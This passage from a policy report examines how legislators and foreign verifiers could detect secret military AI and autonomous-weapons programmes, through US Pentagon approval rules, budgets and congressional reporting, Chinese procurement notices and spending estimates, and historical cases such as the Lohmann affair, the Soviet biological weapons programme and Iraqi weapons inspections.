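Much of the money for 2027 also depends on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Yeni Safak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth was still urging Congress in September to pass a $350 billion reconciliation package. Such laws can describe a large sum in a few words. The 2025 law set aside $145 million for AI in one-way attack drones and naval systems without naming a programme. Legislators can ask for details later, but they will already have approved the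 money.

#### Secret programmes

Classified annexes to the budget and the annual defence bill give details that the public versions omit. Members of Congress can generally arrange to read them in a secure room, but they cannot discuss them publicly or ask an outside engineer what an entry means.

The department runs much of its compartmented work as special access programmes. By law, it must report on these every year to the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, and give them 30 days' notice before starting a new one. But the secretary may waive full reporting for a programme if he judges that the reporting would harm national security. He must then inform only the chair and ranking minority member of each committee and of the two defence subcommittees on appropriations. At most twelve of Congress's 535 voting members are then informed, or eight if the same people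 lead the appropriations committees and their defence subcommittees.

Even a waived programme is not legally hidden from Congress. If the secretary briefs those twelve members honestly, they know it exists and roughly what it costs. It is much less certain that they could tell if a weapon in it attacks without a human decision. They have many other duties and few cleared staff, and they would have to think to ask about this during a briefing that the department controls. If the department misdescribed a programme, hardly anyone else could notice.

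### How the Pentagon approves autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the revision, told reporters that the directive sets requirements but bans no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

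If a weapon needs review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development begins. Before the forces field it, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition. Both panels consider whether the design leaves room for human judgement, whether realistic tests support it and whether it complies with the law of war. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need, but cannot waive the legal check.

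Many weapons never reach the panels. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected. It also exempts some supervised defences, such as a ship's guns for shooting down incoming missiles. It can be hard to tell whether a weapon is semi-autonomous. A missile may qualify if the operator selects a group of vehicles and the missile picks one, but it probably doesn't if the operator selects a valley and the missile looks for vehicles there. A working group and a flowchart, which Breaking Defense described as helpful clarifications, guide officials through such cases, but the department still classifies its own weapons.

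The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes. Software that ranks targets for a human to approve may also escape the review panels, because it doesn't fire anything. This is a large gap, since an operator who hurries through a list of suggested targets may exercise less judgement than the crew of a supervised missile defence. It would close if software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike also counted as a weapon system, as *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues it should.

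#### What Congress hears about approvals

Congress has gradually required the department to report more to it. The defence law for 2024 requires notice within 30 days of any change to the directive. The law for 2025 requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The law for 2026 added notice of waivers. These reports and notices are probably the committees' most useful evidence on weapon functions. A legislator who hears about a new weapon elsewhere can check whether the reports include it and, if they don't, ask why.

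The reports go to the defence committees, and none appears to be public. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many weapons the panels have approved or rejected, or how often the deputy secretary has waived a review. Even the committees learn only about weapons that officials have classified as autonomous.

The rules may also be about to change. Trump's June memorandum told Hegseth to update the directive by 3 September 2026 and to review it every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending in late July and warned that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. No new version appears to have come out by late November. If Hegseth has changed the directive without publishing the new version, the committees should know because of the 30-day rule. A narrower definition of autonomy could shrink their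 reports even if the weapons stayed the same.

### Fewer testers and a new command

Approval depends on evidence that a weapon works as its makers claim. In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to judge this independently of the people buying the weapons. The director reports to Congress every year on how major systems performed in realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

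The armed services still test their own weapons, and some of the office's work may have duplicated theirs. But a service that wants a weapon has a reason to interpret its test results generously. Independent testing also matters more for AI than for most equipment, because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after it has passed its tests. With half the staff, the office must either review fewer systems or examine each less closely. The department's inspector general could also investigate, but Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025.

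While the department was cutting its testers, it was expanding the forces that will use autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. It is to become the twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*), and each service will set up its own component under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

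The new command could help overseers. The Senate must confirm its commander, who can expect to testify every year, and spending now spread across the services might become easier to track. But Hegseth wants the command to have powers like those of a service, which suggests that it will both use the weapons and have a large say in buying them. It would then have strong reasons to field them quickly, with fewer independent testers to slow it down.

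### Bills to put human control into law

The secretary can rewrite a directive but not a statute, which only Congress can change. On 4 June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would set legal requirements for human judgement when autonomous weapons use force. *Kelly Introduces Bills to Smartly Integrate AI into U.S. Military*, published by his office, says the bill covers the development, testing and use of these weapons. A companion bill, the Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act, would have the department assess how AI affects soldiers' skills and how to keep their judgement independent when the software fails or an enemy tampers with it. These skills also matter for human control, because a person who can no longer do the job without the machine is poorly placed to overrule it.

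Kelly had already pressed the department on this at a hearing. According to the transcript from Capitol Releases, a witness told him that every weapon must comply with the law of armed conflict. Kelly replied that this law might not have dealt with the issue and that Congress should write a framework.

The Senate Armed Services Committee added a version of Kelly's measure to the annual defence bill within two weeks, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026). Frudd (2026) reports that neither of Kelly's bills had passed by late November. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would require a human to authorise when and how autonomous lethal weapons fire, according to the Office of Sen. Slotkin.

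Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would cover lethal targeting support, cyber operations with outside effects and domestic surveillance as well as autonomous weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026). It would therefore apply to cyber systems that Directive 3000.09 does not cover and to targeting software that it might not cover.

Any of these laws would give courts and inspectors a firmer standard than a policy that the secretary can withdraw. But they would produce little new evidence unless they also required units to keep records and let someone outside the chain of command read them. A Senate draft of the defence bill comes closer. It would require the Pentagon to review AI models and keep a repository of incidents in which AI systems fail, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, which Rocco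 wrote for an advocacy group that supports the measures. The repository would include malfunctions that someone reports, but an attack without approval might never count as an incident if the weapon hit what its commander wanted.

The United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence has published its AI principles and, since November 2024, a detailed directive on assessing and managing the risks of AI in defence. The government says that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate" human involvement. Outsiders can read these rules but can't see how officials apply them to particular weapons. Britain also has no equivalent of the American law that requires yearly reports on secret programmes to legislative committees. Congress therefore has stronger rights on paper than Parliament, but neither country gives the public much evidence of compliance.

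### How much should overseers see?

The military has a strong case against publishing technical details. An enemy who knew which American drones can attack without a radio link would know which ones jamming cannot stop. A long list of unclassified projects might also reveal which problems the Pentagon considers urgent, even if each entry reveals little on its own.

The case against showing the same material to cleared legislators is weaker, since Congress already handles nuclear plans and intelligence operations. Telling few people about a programme limits leaks, but if only a dozen hear of it and none has time to study it, the oversight is largely nominal. The department also admits that it handles classification badly. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the department began the trial in October 2026 and that its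 memo blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". An overseer therefore has reason to ask whether particular information is secret to protect a weapon or only because of an old rule.

The department could publish how many weapons the panels approved, rejected or exempted each year, and how many reviews the deputy secretary waived, without naming any of the weapons. Legislators outside the defence committees could then at least see whether waivers were rare, and an enemy would learn very little.

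How well the present system would detect a violation depends a good deal on where it leaves records:

| Violation | Would overseers catch it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An unclassified autonomous weapon enters development without review | Probably | It has a budget line, contractors and test plans to compare with the reports |
| Officials label an autonomous weapon semi-autonomous | Perhaps | Only if testers or committee staff examine how it works |
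| A secret programme skips its review | Unlikely if waived | At most twelve legislators hear of it, from the department itself |
| An update lets an approved drone attack without a command | Unlikely | The budget and the project list stay the same |
| Operators approve targets without examining them | Very unlikely | No report to Congress covers single strikes |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tested the system by planting violations in it. Whistleblowers and journalists could improve the odds of detection in every row, but auditors cannot rely on them.

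The last two violations would break a pledge like the one at Shenzhen, or the limits Anthropic wanted, more directly than missing paperwork would. Detecting them would require records from the units themselves. Since September 2026 the department has required teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A similar record for targeting would need to show which software version suggested each target, who approved it and how many seconds that person spent reviewing the target.

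## Following the money from outside: Weimar Germany and China

Congress can order the Pentagon to open its accounts. Foreign governments and journalists have no such power, so they have to rely on public evidence of a military's spending, such as company records, contract notices and published budgets. Such evidence exposed part of a secret German programme in 1927, and analysts now use it to study China's military AI.

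### The Lohmann affair

After Germany lost the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having submarines or military aircraft, but the German navy went on developing both. From 1923 Captain Walter Lohmann, who ran the navy's transport department, managed secret funds to pay for this work. The money came from sales of old warships and equipment, and from an emergency fund that the government had set up when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr that year. It bypassed the ordinary budget, so parliament could not track how he spent it.

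Lohmann worked through companies. He supported a design office in The Hague, founded by German shipyards, that designed submarines for foreign navies. This kept German engineers in practice without building anything in Germany. Other firms worked on seaplanes and fast motorboats. He also put money into ordinary businesses, including a bank, a bacon exporter and Phoebus, a Berlin film company that was supposed to make patriotic films. Phoebus lost money, and Lohmann supported it with loans and state guarantees, some of which he had no authority to give.

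In August 1927 the newspaper *Berliner Tageblatt* reported that navy money backed the failing company. The head of the national audit office examined Lohmann's dealings, but the government kept most of his findings secret. The navy dismissed Lohmann in January 1928, but he never stood trial. The defence minister, Otto Gessler, resigned the same month, and the head of the navy, Hans Zenker, left his post in September.

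Phoebus exposed the secret because it owed money to people outside the navy, who had no reason to keep quiet. The submarine office, which had real customers and no aggrieved creditors, kept operating. One of its designs, built in Finland, became the model for the first new submarines Germany commissioned in 1935.

#### Ministers who knew

The scandal did bring tighter civilian control. In October 1928 the heads of the army and navy told the cabinet about their secret programmes. The chancellor, Hermann Müller, was a Social Democrat whose party had long criticised the military's secrecy. His ministers still accepted responsibility for the work, on condition that the forces started nothing more without their knowledge. Officials from the finance ministry and the audit office then helped check the secret accounts, and the banned work continued.

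This was a real improvement in domestic oversight, since elected ministers now knew what the forces were doing and what it cost. It did nothing for compliance with the treaty, because the people checking the money had agreed to the violation. It probably also made detection harder for foreign governments, because an officer watched by auditors was less likely to invest navy money in another failing film company.

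Germans who told the public about such work risked prison. In 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne* published an article on secret military aviation, some of which parliament's budget committee had already discussed. In November 1931 a court sentenced its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and the article's author, Walter Kreiser, to 18 months in prison for betraying military secrets.

Legislators today could make the same choice as Müller's cabinet. If they learn in a closed briefing that their forces have drones that attack without approval, they may fund more of them. A foreign verifier therefore can't treat another country's civilian oversight as evidence that the country is complying with an international limit.

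### What Chinese contract notices reveal

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertises some of its purchases to attract bids from civilian firms and universities as well as state-owned arms companies. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from January 2023 to December 2024. Each notice names the product or service and the winner, and about three-quarters give a price.

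The researchers found the notices by searching for hundreds of Chinese terms, from "neural network" to "swarm". They then sorted the results by checking the titles against a second list of terms, and separately had a language model from OpenAI classify each notice. They accepted the answer when the two methods agreed, and a person decided the remaining cases.

Their definition of AI was broad. It covered anything that might involve developing or using AI, including data collection and hardware that could run it, and the title terms included "server" and "data". An order for fairly ordinary computers could therefore count, while a missile that recognises its own targets would be left out if the notice never mentioned the software. Such sorting can be uncertain, as an earlier CSET study of 343 Chinese military contracts shows. According to a newsletter quoted in CSET's *IBM Watson Leaves China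 in Defeat* (2021), the researchers used an AI assistant to check how they had divided the contracts among seven uses, and its classifications initially differed from theirs half the time.

In the 2023–24 notices, contracts won by state-owned companies averaged about $747,000, more than four times the average for other bidders. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of radars and command systems, won 90 contracts. But of the 338 organisations that won at least two contracts, 243 were companies that reported no state ownership. The notices also included some universities not known to do much military work. East China Normal University, which an Australian research institute had rated as low risk, won five contracts, including one for software to help unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

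This is where the notices are most useful. They give outsiders names to investigate, including some that existing lists of military suppliers lack. They also suggest that purchases are growing. The PLA published 1,039 of these notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of a fifth. (McFaul and colleagues put it at 16%, but their own counts give 20%.)

The notices are a much poorer guide to how much China spends. The 2,090 with prices add up to $535.5 million over two years, or about $256,000 each. The yearly average is less than a thousandth of what outsiders think China spends on its military, and about 2% of what the Pentagon requested for autonomy in its 2026 budget. China almost certainly spends far more on military AI. In 2021 CSET judged the PLA's investment in AI roughly equal to that of the US military, although the Pentagon had no reliable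 total for its own AI spending.

#### The requests behind the contracts

*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines an earlier stage of procurement, the requests in which the PLA describes what it wants to buy. It draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years and concentrates on those for command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. Many are very specific. One was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for software to support targeting decisions, or for ways to detect American ships and submarines.

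According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees decision-support software partly as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. If so, its commanders may expect officers to defer to the software, which would make a promise of human involvement less meaningful. But a request for software can't show how much say officers will keep once they have the software.

Both collections leave out classified documents, and the award notices for the first four months of 2023 are incomplete. The requests include no major weapons systems. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments. The requests also do not show whether anything worked or entered service. McFaul and colleagues note that a firm that does well on a public contract may then get others by invitation rather than public tender. A project could therefore disappear from the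 public record just as it becomes militarily important.

Even the notices the PLA did publish can be vague. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has close ties to the military, won almost $700,000 for "the Design and Verification of a Certain Model Algorithm". The requests are no longer available online, and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual documents because they are sensitive. Other researchers therefore cannot easily check the findings, and Beijing could dismiss them as invented. The PLA can also stop publishing notices whenever it decides secrecy matters more than attracting new suppliers.

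### The gap in China's defence budget

A military can withhold a contract notice more easily than it can hide the whole cost of its forces, so analysts also study national totals. China's official defence budget for 2026 is 1.91 trillion yuan, about $277 billion, according to Defense News' *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7% amid purge of generals* (2026). Outsiders think China spends more than its official budgets show. For 2025, CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* compares an official budget of about $247 billion with estimates of $335.5 billion from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and $341 billion from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS). SIPRI (2026) calculates that China's spending rose by 7.4% in 2025, the fastest growth in a decade.

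Other estimates vary far more. In 2025 the Pentagon thought that China might be spending 32% to 63% more than its official budget. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that a figure of $700 billion has circulated in the US Senate. Some of the variation comes from price adjustments rather than concealment. A 2024 study that CSIS cites reached $471 billion by allowing for lower prices in China.

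SIPRI has explained its own figure in detail. Tian and Su (2021), in *A New Estimate of China's Military Expenditure*, added 448 billion yuan to the official budget for 2019, which brought the total to 1,660 billion yuan:

| Spending outside the official budget, 2019 | Billion yuan | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Military research, development and testing | 172.6 | An assumed share of central science spending |
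| Pensions and payments to former soldiers | 139.9 | Lines in the state budget |
| People's Armed Police, a paramilitary force | 123.6 | Government accounts |
| Coast guard | 11.1 | Half its estimated cost, adjusted for the growing number of ships |
| Arms imports and extra construction | 0.6 | An estimate for imports, budget documents for construction |

Pensions and the armed police make up almost 60% of the gap, and neither is a secret weapons programme. Research is the largest item and the one most likely to include military AI, but the estimate for it is highly uncertain, as Tian and Su acknowledge. SIPRI assumed that 90% of central science spending outside civilian agencies with published accounts was military. It fixed that share using 2011 data, then increased the amount each year in line with total central science spending. If China doubled its military AI research by cutting civilian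 science, the estimate would not change.

Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American defence research laboratory, reviewed how SIPRI and the IISS estimate China's military spending. Both start from China's official total and add what they assume it omits. SIPRI bases its estimate on the Chinese government's own budget documents. This method can correct for known omissions but cannot detect a programme that no document mentions. Agreement between sources can also be misleading. Tian and Su found that almost all Western publications claiming that China paid for arms imports outside its budget either relied on a single 1999 analysis or assumed the claim was true.

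A gap between a budget and an outside estimate is therefore weak evidence of a hidden programme. India pays for paramilitary forces through its home ministry, and the United States pays for nuclear weapons through its energy department. Germany again pays for some of its military outside the ordinary budget, this time openly, to get round its limits on government debt. China's official figure also seems to have become more complete since 2002, when the Pentagon thought actual spending might be up to four times the published budget.

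SIPRI estimates that the classified share of Russia's national defence budget rose from 73% in 2024 to about 79% in 2025. Outsiders can therefore estimate how much Russia spends in secret, but they can't see what the money buys.

### The UN Report on Military Expenditures

States can also report their spending to one another. The UN General Assembly set up the UN Report on Military Expenditures in 1980 and invites every member to file a return each year. Filing is voluntary, and the UN does not audit the returns. Only about 80 states a year filed at the peak in the early 2000s, and fewer have filed recently. China joined in 2007 and says it reports annually, but CSIS lists available Chinese returns for only eight financial years, most recently 2024.

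On the full UN form, states report spending on personnel, operations, procurement, construction and research, and break some of this down by service and by type of equipment, such as aircraft or ships. They may use a simpler form instead. China's returns have three headings: personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment accounted for 42.4% of its spending in 2024, the highest share in any available return.

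Neither form has a heading for AI. A military that develops software to pick out targets for drones could report the programmers under personnel, the rented computing under operations and the drones under equipment. Even if every figure were accurate, a reader couldn't tell from the return that the software exists.

### Why software is hard to trace

Financial evidence is best at finding things that are large, physical and bought from outsiders. Consider three purchases, with invented prices:

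- a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, for $5 billion;
- 50,000 small drones, for $100 million;
- six months' work by 20 engineers, who rewrite the drones' software so that they attack without a command, for $2 million.

None of these purchases would stand out in an estimate of China's total spending, since the SIPRI and IISS estimates for 2025 differ by more than $5 billion. The data centre would still leave building contracts, power connections and perhaps chip sales records, and the drone factory would have to order motors, batteries and cameras in bulk. But the $2 million for engineers, which is the purchase that would break a rule against attacking without a command, may go entirely on salaries that the force can spread over several budget lines. The engineers may also be working from civilian code that steers delivery drones.

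This affects what an observer should conclude from finding nothing. Suppose again that the observer starts 70% confident that a state is complying, and ignore false alarms. If analysts would find traces of a secret data centre 80% of the time, finding none raises the observer's confidence to 92%. If they would find traces of a secret software project only 5% of the time, finding none raises it to 71%, the same as after the leader's pledge in the earlier example.

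### What a disclosure rule would have to list

Governments could agree to disclose what they spend on military AI, but a single total would be of little use. A price threshold would fail too, because a rule that covered only projects above $10 million would miss the rewritten drone software. The rule should instead depend on what the software does. Any program that finds, ranks or attacks targets would need its own entry, however little it cost, with:

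- the weapon or command system that uses it, and how much of that system's budget goes on software, including updates after delivery;
- the computing it needs, in chips or hours of chip use as well as money, because prices change;
- the cost of collecting and labelling data and of testing;
- every account that pays for it, including science ministries, local governments, paramilitary forces and ordinary operating budgets;
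- the contractor, its parent company and any university involved.

A state would also have to give a total for classified AI work, so that others could at least see whether it was growing.

Few governments would show rivals the individual entries. A more realistic arrangement would give the entries to the state's own cleared auditors and the totals to other governments. The auditors could compare the entries with invoices and payrolls, but they might find a violation and keep it to themselves, as Müller's cabinet did.

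If foreign verifiers did get the list of contractors, public notices would become much more useful to them. Suppose analysts collected 2,000 contract notices and could match only 1,800 to entries in the state's declaration. About a tenth of the AI work the military advertises would then be missing from the declaration, and the verifiers could ask about 200 named contracts. They would still learn nothing from the notices about work the military never advertised.

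## Two hidden programmes that treaties and inspectors missed

A military can keep a programme out of contract notices, budgets and declarations. The Soviet Union did this with biological weapons and Iraq with nuclear ones, although each had joined a treaty that banned them. The Soviet Union's treaty did not provide for inspections, and the inspectors who visited Iraq under its treaty reported nothing wrong. Insiders did much to expose both programmes, but in 2002–03 a human source also helped persuade Western governments that Iraq had weapons that did not exist.

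### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It allows work with dangerous microbes for protective or peaceful purposes, such as testing vaccines. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the convention relies on states to settle suspicions by consulting each other, instead of on inspections.

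The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was preparing to expand its biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to expand to 1969–71, when a leading biochemist persuaded the party and the army that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, a network of institutes with a civilian cover story.

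Kenneth Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director until 1992, later told the US Congress that he had been responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 sites, and that the whole programme employed more than 60,000 people (Alibek 1998, *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations*). He said the programme had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of smallpox and plague. These figures come from one insider, and outsiders cannot check them because the military's records are still secret.

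According to Zilinskas, the Soviet government classified this programme more highly than its nuclear weapons. Even the managers of Biopreparat did not know how the armed forces planned to use what it made.

The lack of verification also hurt the side that was complying. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969 and let journalists watch the destruction of the weapons. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. For years afterwards, KGB officers told Soviet weapons scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. Zilinskas thinks the top intelligence officials knew better, but the United States had no agreed way to prove to anyone else that it had stopped.

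### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The spores came from Compound 19, a military site where maintenance workers had not replaced a filter. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published American intelligence reports on the outbreak from that time.

The first reports came from émigrés that October, and the CIA judged that there was too little evidence to blame a weapons accident. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and signs that the defence minister had visited the city. By March 1980 the Pentagon's intelligence agency thought the evidence pointed strongly to an illegal store of biological agents. The United States had held some of this evidence for almost a year, but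 nobody had known to look for it before the émigrés' reports.

The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and vets had reported dead animals before doctors reported dead people. The authorities refused to let foreign investigators into the city. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to examine the evidence, came to doubt the American account. He saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax that infected meat would cause, which made him distrust the intelligence sources. A visiting American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had also noticed nothing unusual. Meselson's doubts probably grew when a separate American accusation, about toxins in Southeast Asia, turned out to be unsubstantiated. In 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

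He changed his mind after Russia let him investigate on site in 1992 and 1993. Autopsy slides showed that victims had inhaled the spores, and a map showed that nearly all of them had been in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. The intelligence agencies had been right about the leak, but partly for the wrong reason. Because people kept dying for nearly two months, analysts had assumed that the later victims ate infected meat, but inhaled anthrax can take weeks to cause symptoms.

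Proof of the leak was not enough to establish a violation. Meselson estimated that a gram or less had been released, an amount that might have come from permitted defensive research. American weapons specialists scoffed at this estimate and argued that the release amounted to pounds. A declassified CIA assessment describes the wider difficulty that the Soviet programme could limit itself to work that might pass as defensive and still produce enough agent for weapons within months of starting production.

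### What the defectors added

By the mid-1980s the United States was openly accusing the Soviet Union of running a large biological weapons programme, and the accusations understated it. But the evidence was mostly circumstantial until Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. (Most accounts say October, though Zilinskas says March.) He described the organisation and its work, which included genetically engineering microbes. In May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a formal protest in Moscow.

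*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet documents to show how officials responded. That January, the foreign ministry had suggested telling the West slightly more about Sverdlovsk. The defence minister objected, partly because exchanging information would contradict earlier denials. The day after the protest, the Politburo member responsible for the arms industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that officials lied to each other and to Gorbachev as well as to the world. In August, the foreign minister told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

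Wasil and colleagues write that the convention failed to detect the programme and that defectors exposed it. Their criticism of the convention is fair, but Western governments had already suspected a violation for a decade when Pasechnik gave them the names of sites to visit and details specific enough to confront Moscow with. By then the programme had been violating the convention for well over a decade.

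### Visits that settled little

In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat institutes that Pasechnik had known well. The two sides had spent months negotiating the terms, which gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the hosts kept the visitors out of parts of the main research building, including chambers for testing airborne microbes. The experts left more suspicious, but without proof.

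Alibek joined a return visit to American sites that December. He later said the visit showed him that the United States had no offensive programme, contrary to what the KGB had told him, and that this helped him decide to leave. He defected in 1992, so opening its own laboratories had helped the United States gain a far better source on the Soviet ones.

Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation to President Bush in February 1992 and banned the work that April. He complained that some of his experts had tried to keep the truth from him. Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed on further visits, but these covered only civilian sites and stopped in early 1994. Russia never opened the military sites at Sergiyev Posad, Kirov, Yekaterinburg (the former Sverdlovsk) and Strizhi, which Alibek considered the most important. Nobody outside Russia could confirm that the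 whole programme had ended. The US government found Russia's 1992 declaration "incomplete and misleading in certain areas", and by 1998 a Russian general was again denying that the military had caused the outbreak.

### Iraq and the limits of accounting

Iraq had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly visited Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. They were allowed to count and measure the declared material, mostly reactor fuel, at agreed points in the buildings where Iraq kept it, but had no routine right to enter the other buildings on the site. The agency could request a special inspection elsewhere if it had grounds for suspicion, but it had no spies or satellites to find such evidence.

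In some of those other buildings, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War. They also secretly separated a few grams of plutonium. Iraq was building full-scale enrichment plants at two undeclared sites. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to extract bomb material from the declared fuel. Inspectors came that November and confirmed that all the fuel was still there. Iraq's declaration was accurate about the fuel but omitted the enrichment and plutonium work.

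After Iraq's defeat in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much stronger powers by requiring Iraq to open any site they named. Iraq's first declaration still left out its enrichment programme. An Iraqi engineer who had fled to American forces described the electromagnets used for enrichment, and satellite images showed Iraqis moving heavy equipment. In June inspectors photographed a convoy carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment work in July. In September inspectors found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building, and Iraqi guards held the inspectors in the car park for four days.

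By 1995 inspectors had used suppliers' records to show that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals needed. In July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq could guess what he would reveal, so it handed over hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. It also admitted that it had run the crash programme and had filled bombs and missiles with biological agents, neither of which inspectors had uncovered in four years of exceptional access.

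### The Additional Protocol

The agency responded to Iraq, and to undeclared work in North Korea, with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare their nuclear material and many related activities and facilities, including enrichment research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, uranium mines, exports of specialised equipment and every building on a nuclear site.

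Inspectors can check these declarations by visiting any building on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for another reason. They can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of enriched uranium or plutonium. Under these rules, an inspector at Tuwaitha who had finished counting the fuel could have asked to see the building with the electromagnets that same afternoon.

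A secret plant far from any declared site is harder to catch. The protocol lets the agency request access to other places, but someone must first give it a reason to ask. Wasil and colleagues recount that an exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. Iran had not signed the protocol then. Signing is voluntary, though more than 140 states have brought the protocol into force.

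The protocol also changed the kind of finding the agency can give. To assess whether a state's declaration is complete, the agency's analysts compare it with trade records, satellite images, scientific papers and information from other governments. If nothing conflicts, they report no sign of undeclared activity. This finding is a judgement about the available evidence, with no sampling formula like the one for checking 300 declared drones.

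### The opposite error in 2002–03

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Most of the agencies also believed it had restarted its nuclear programme. Inspectors had left Iraq in 1998 but returned in November 2002 with the right to go anywhere. Hans Blix, who had run the International Atomic Energy Agency when it missed Iraq's earlier nuclear programme, led the UN team looking for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles.

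By mid-March his team had made 731 inspections at 411 sites and found no stockpiles. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range, and supervised the destruction of dozens. The atomic energy agency reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It found that documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were forgeries, and that aluminium tubes the CIA had linked to enrichment were probably for rockets.

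These reports did not settle the argument. In 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed its biological weapons and many of its missiles and other munitions, and had kept poor records of it. For instance, it said it had destroyed about 8,500 litres of anthrax, but had little convincing evidence. Blix told the Security Council that missing records did not prove the weapons existed, but that he could not rule it out. Iraq had also lied so often that many officials took the failure to find weapons as a sign that they were well hidden.

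A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how far inspections could have changed officials' minds. Suppose an official is initially 90% sure that the weapons exist, and that three months of inspections would have a 50% chance of finding them if they existed. Finding nothing in that time would lower the official's confidence only to 82%. If each further three months had the same independent chance of finding them, a full year without a find would lower it to 36%. On 7 March Blix said that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months rather than weeks or years. The invasion began on 20 March.

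American investigators later searched the occupied country and found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles. They concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. The prewar claims were therefore a false alarm, and two human sources show how it came about:

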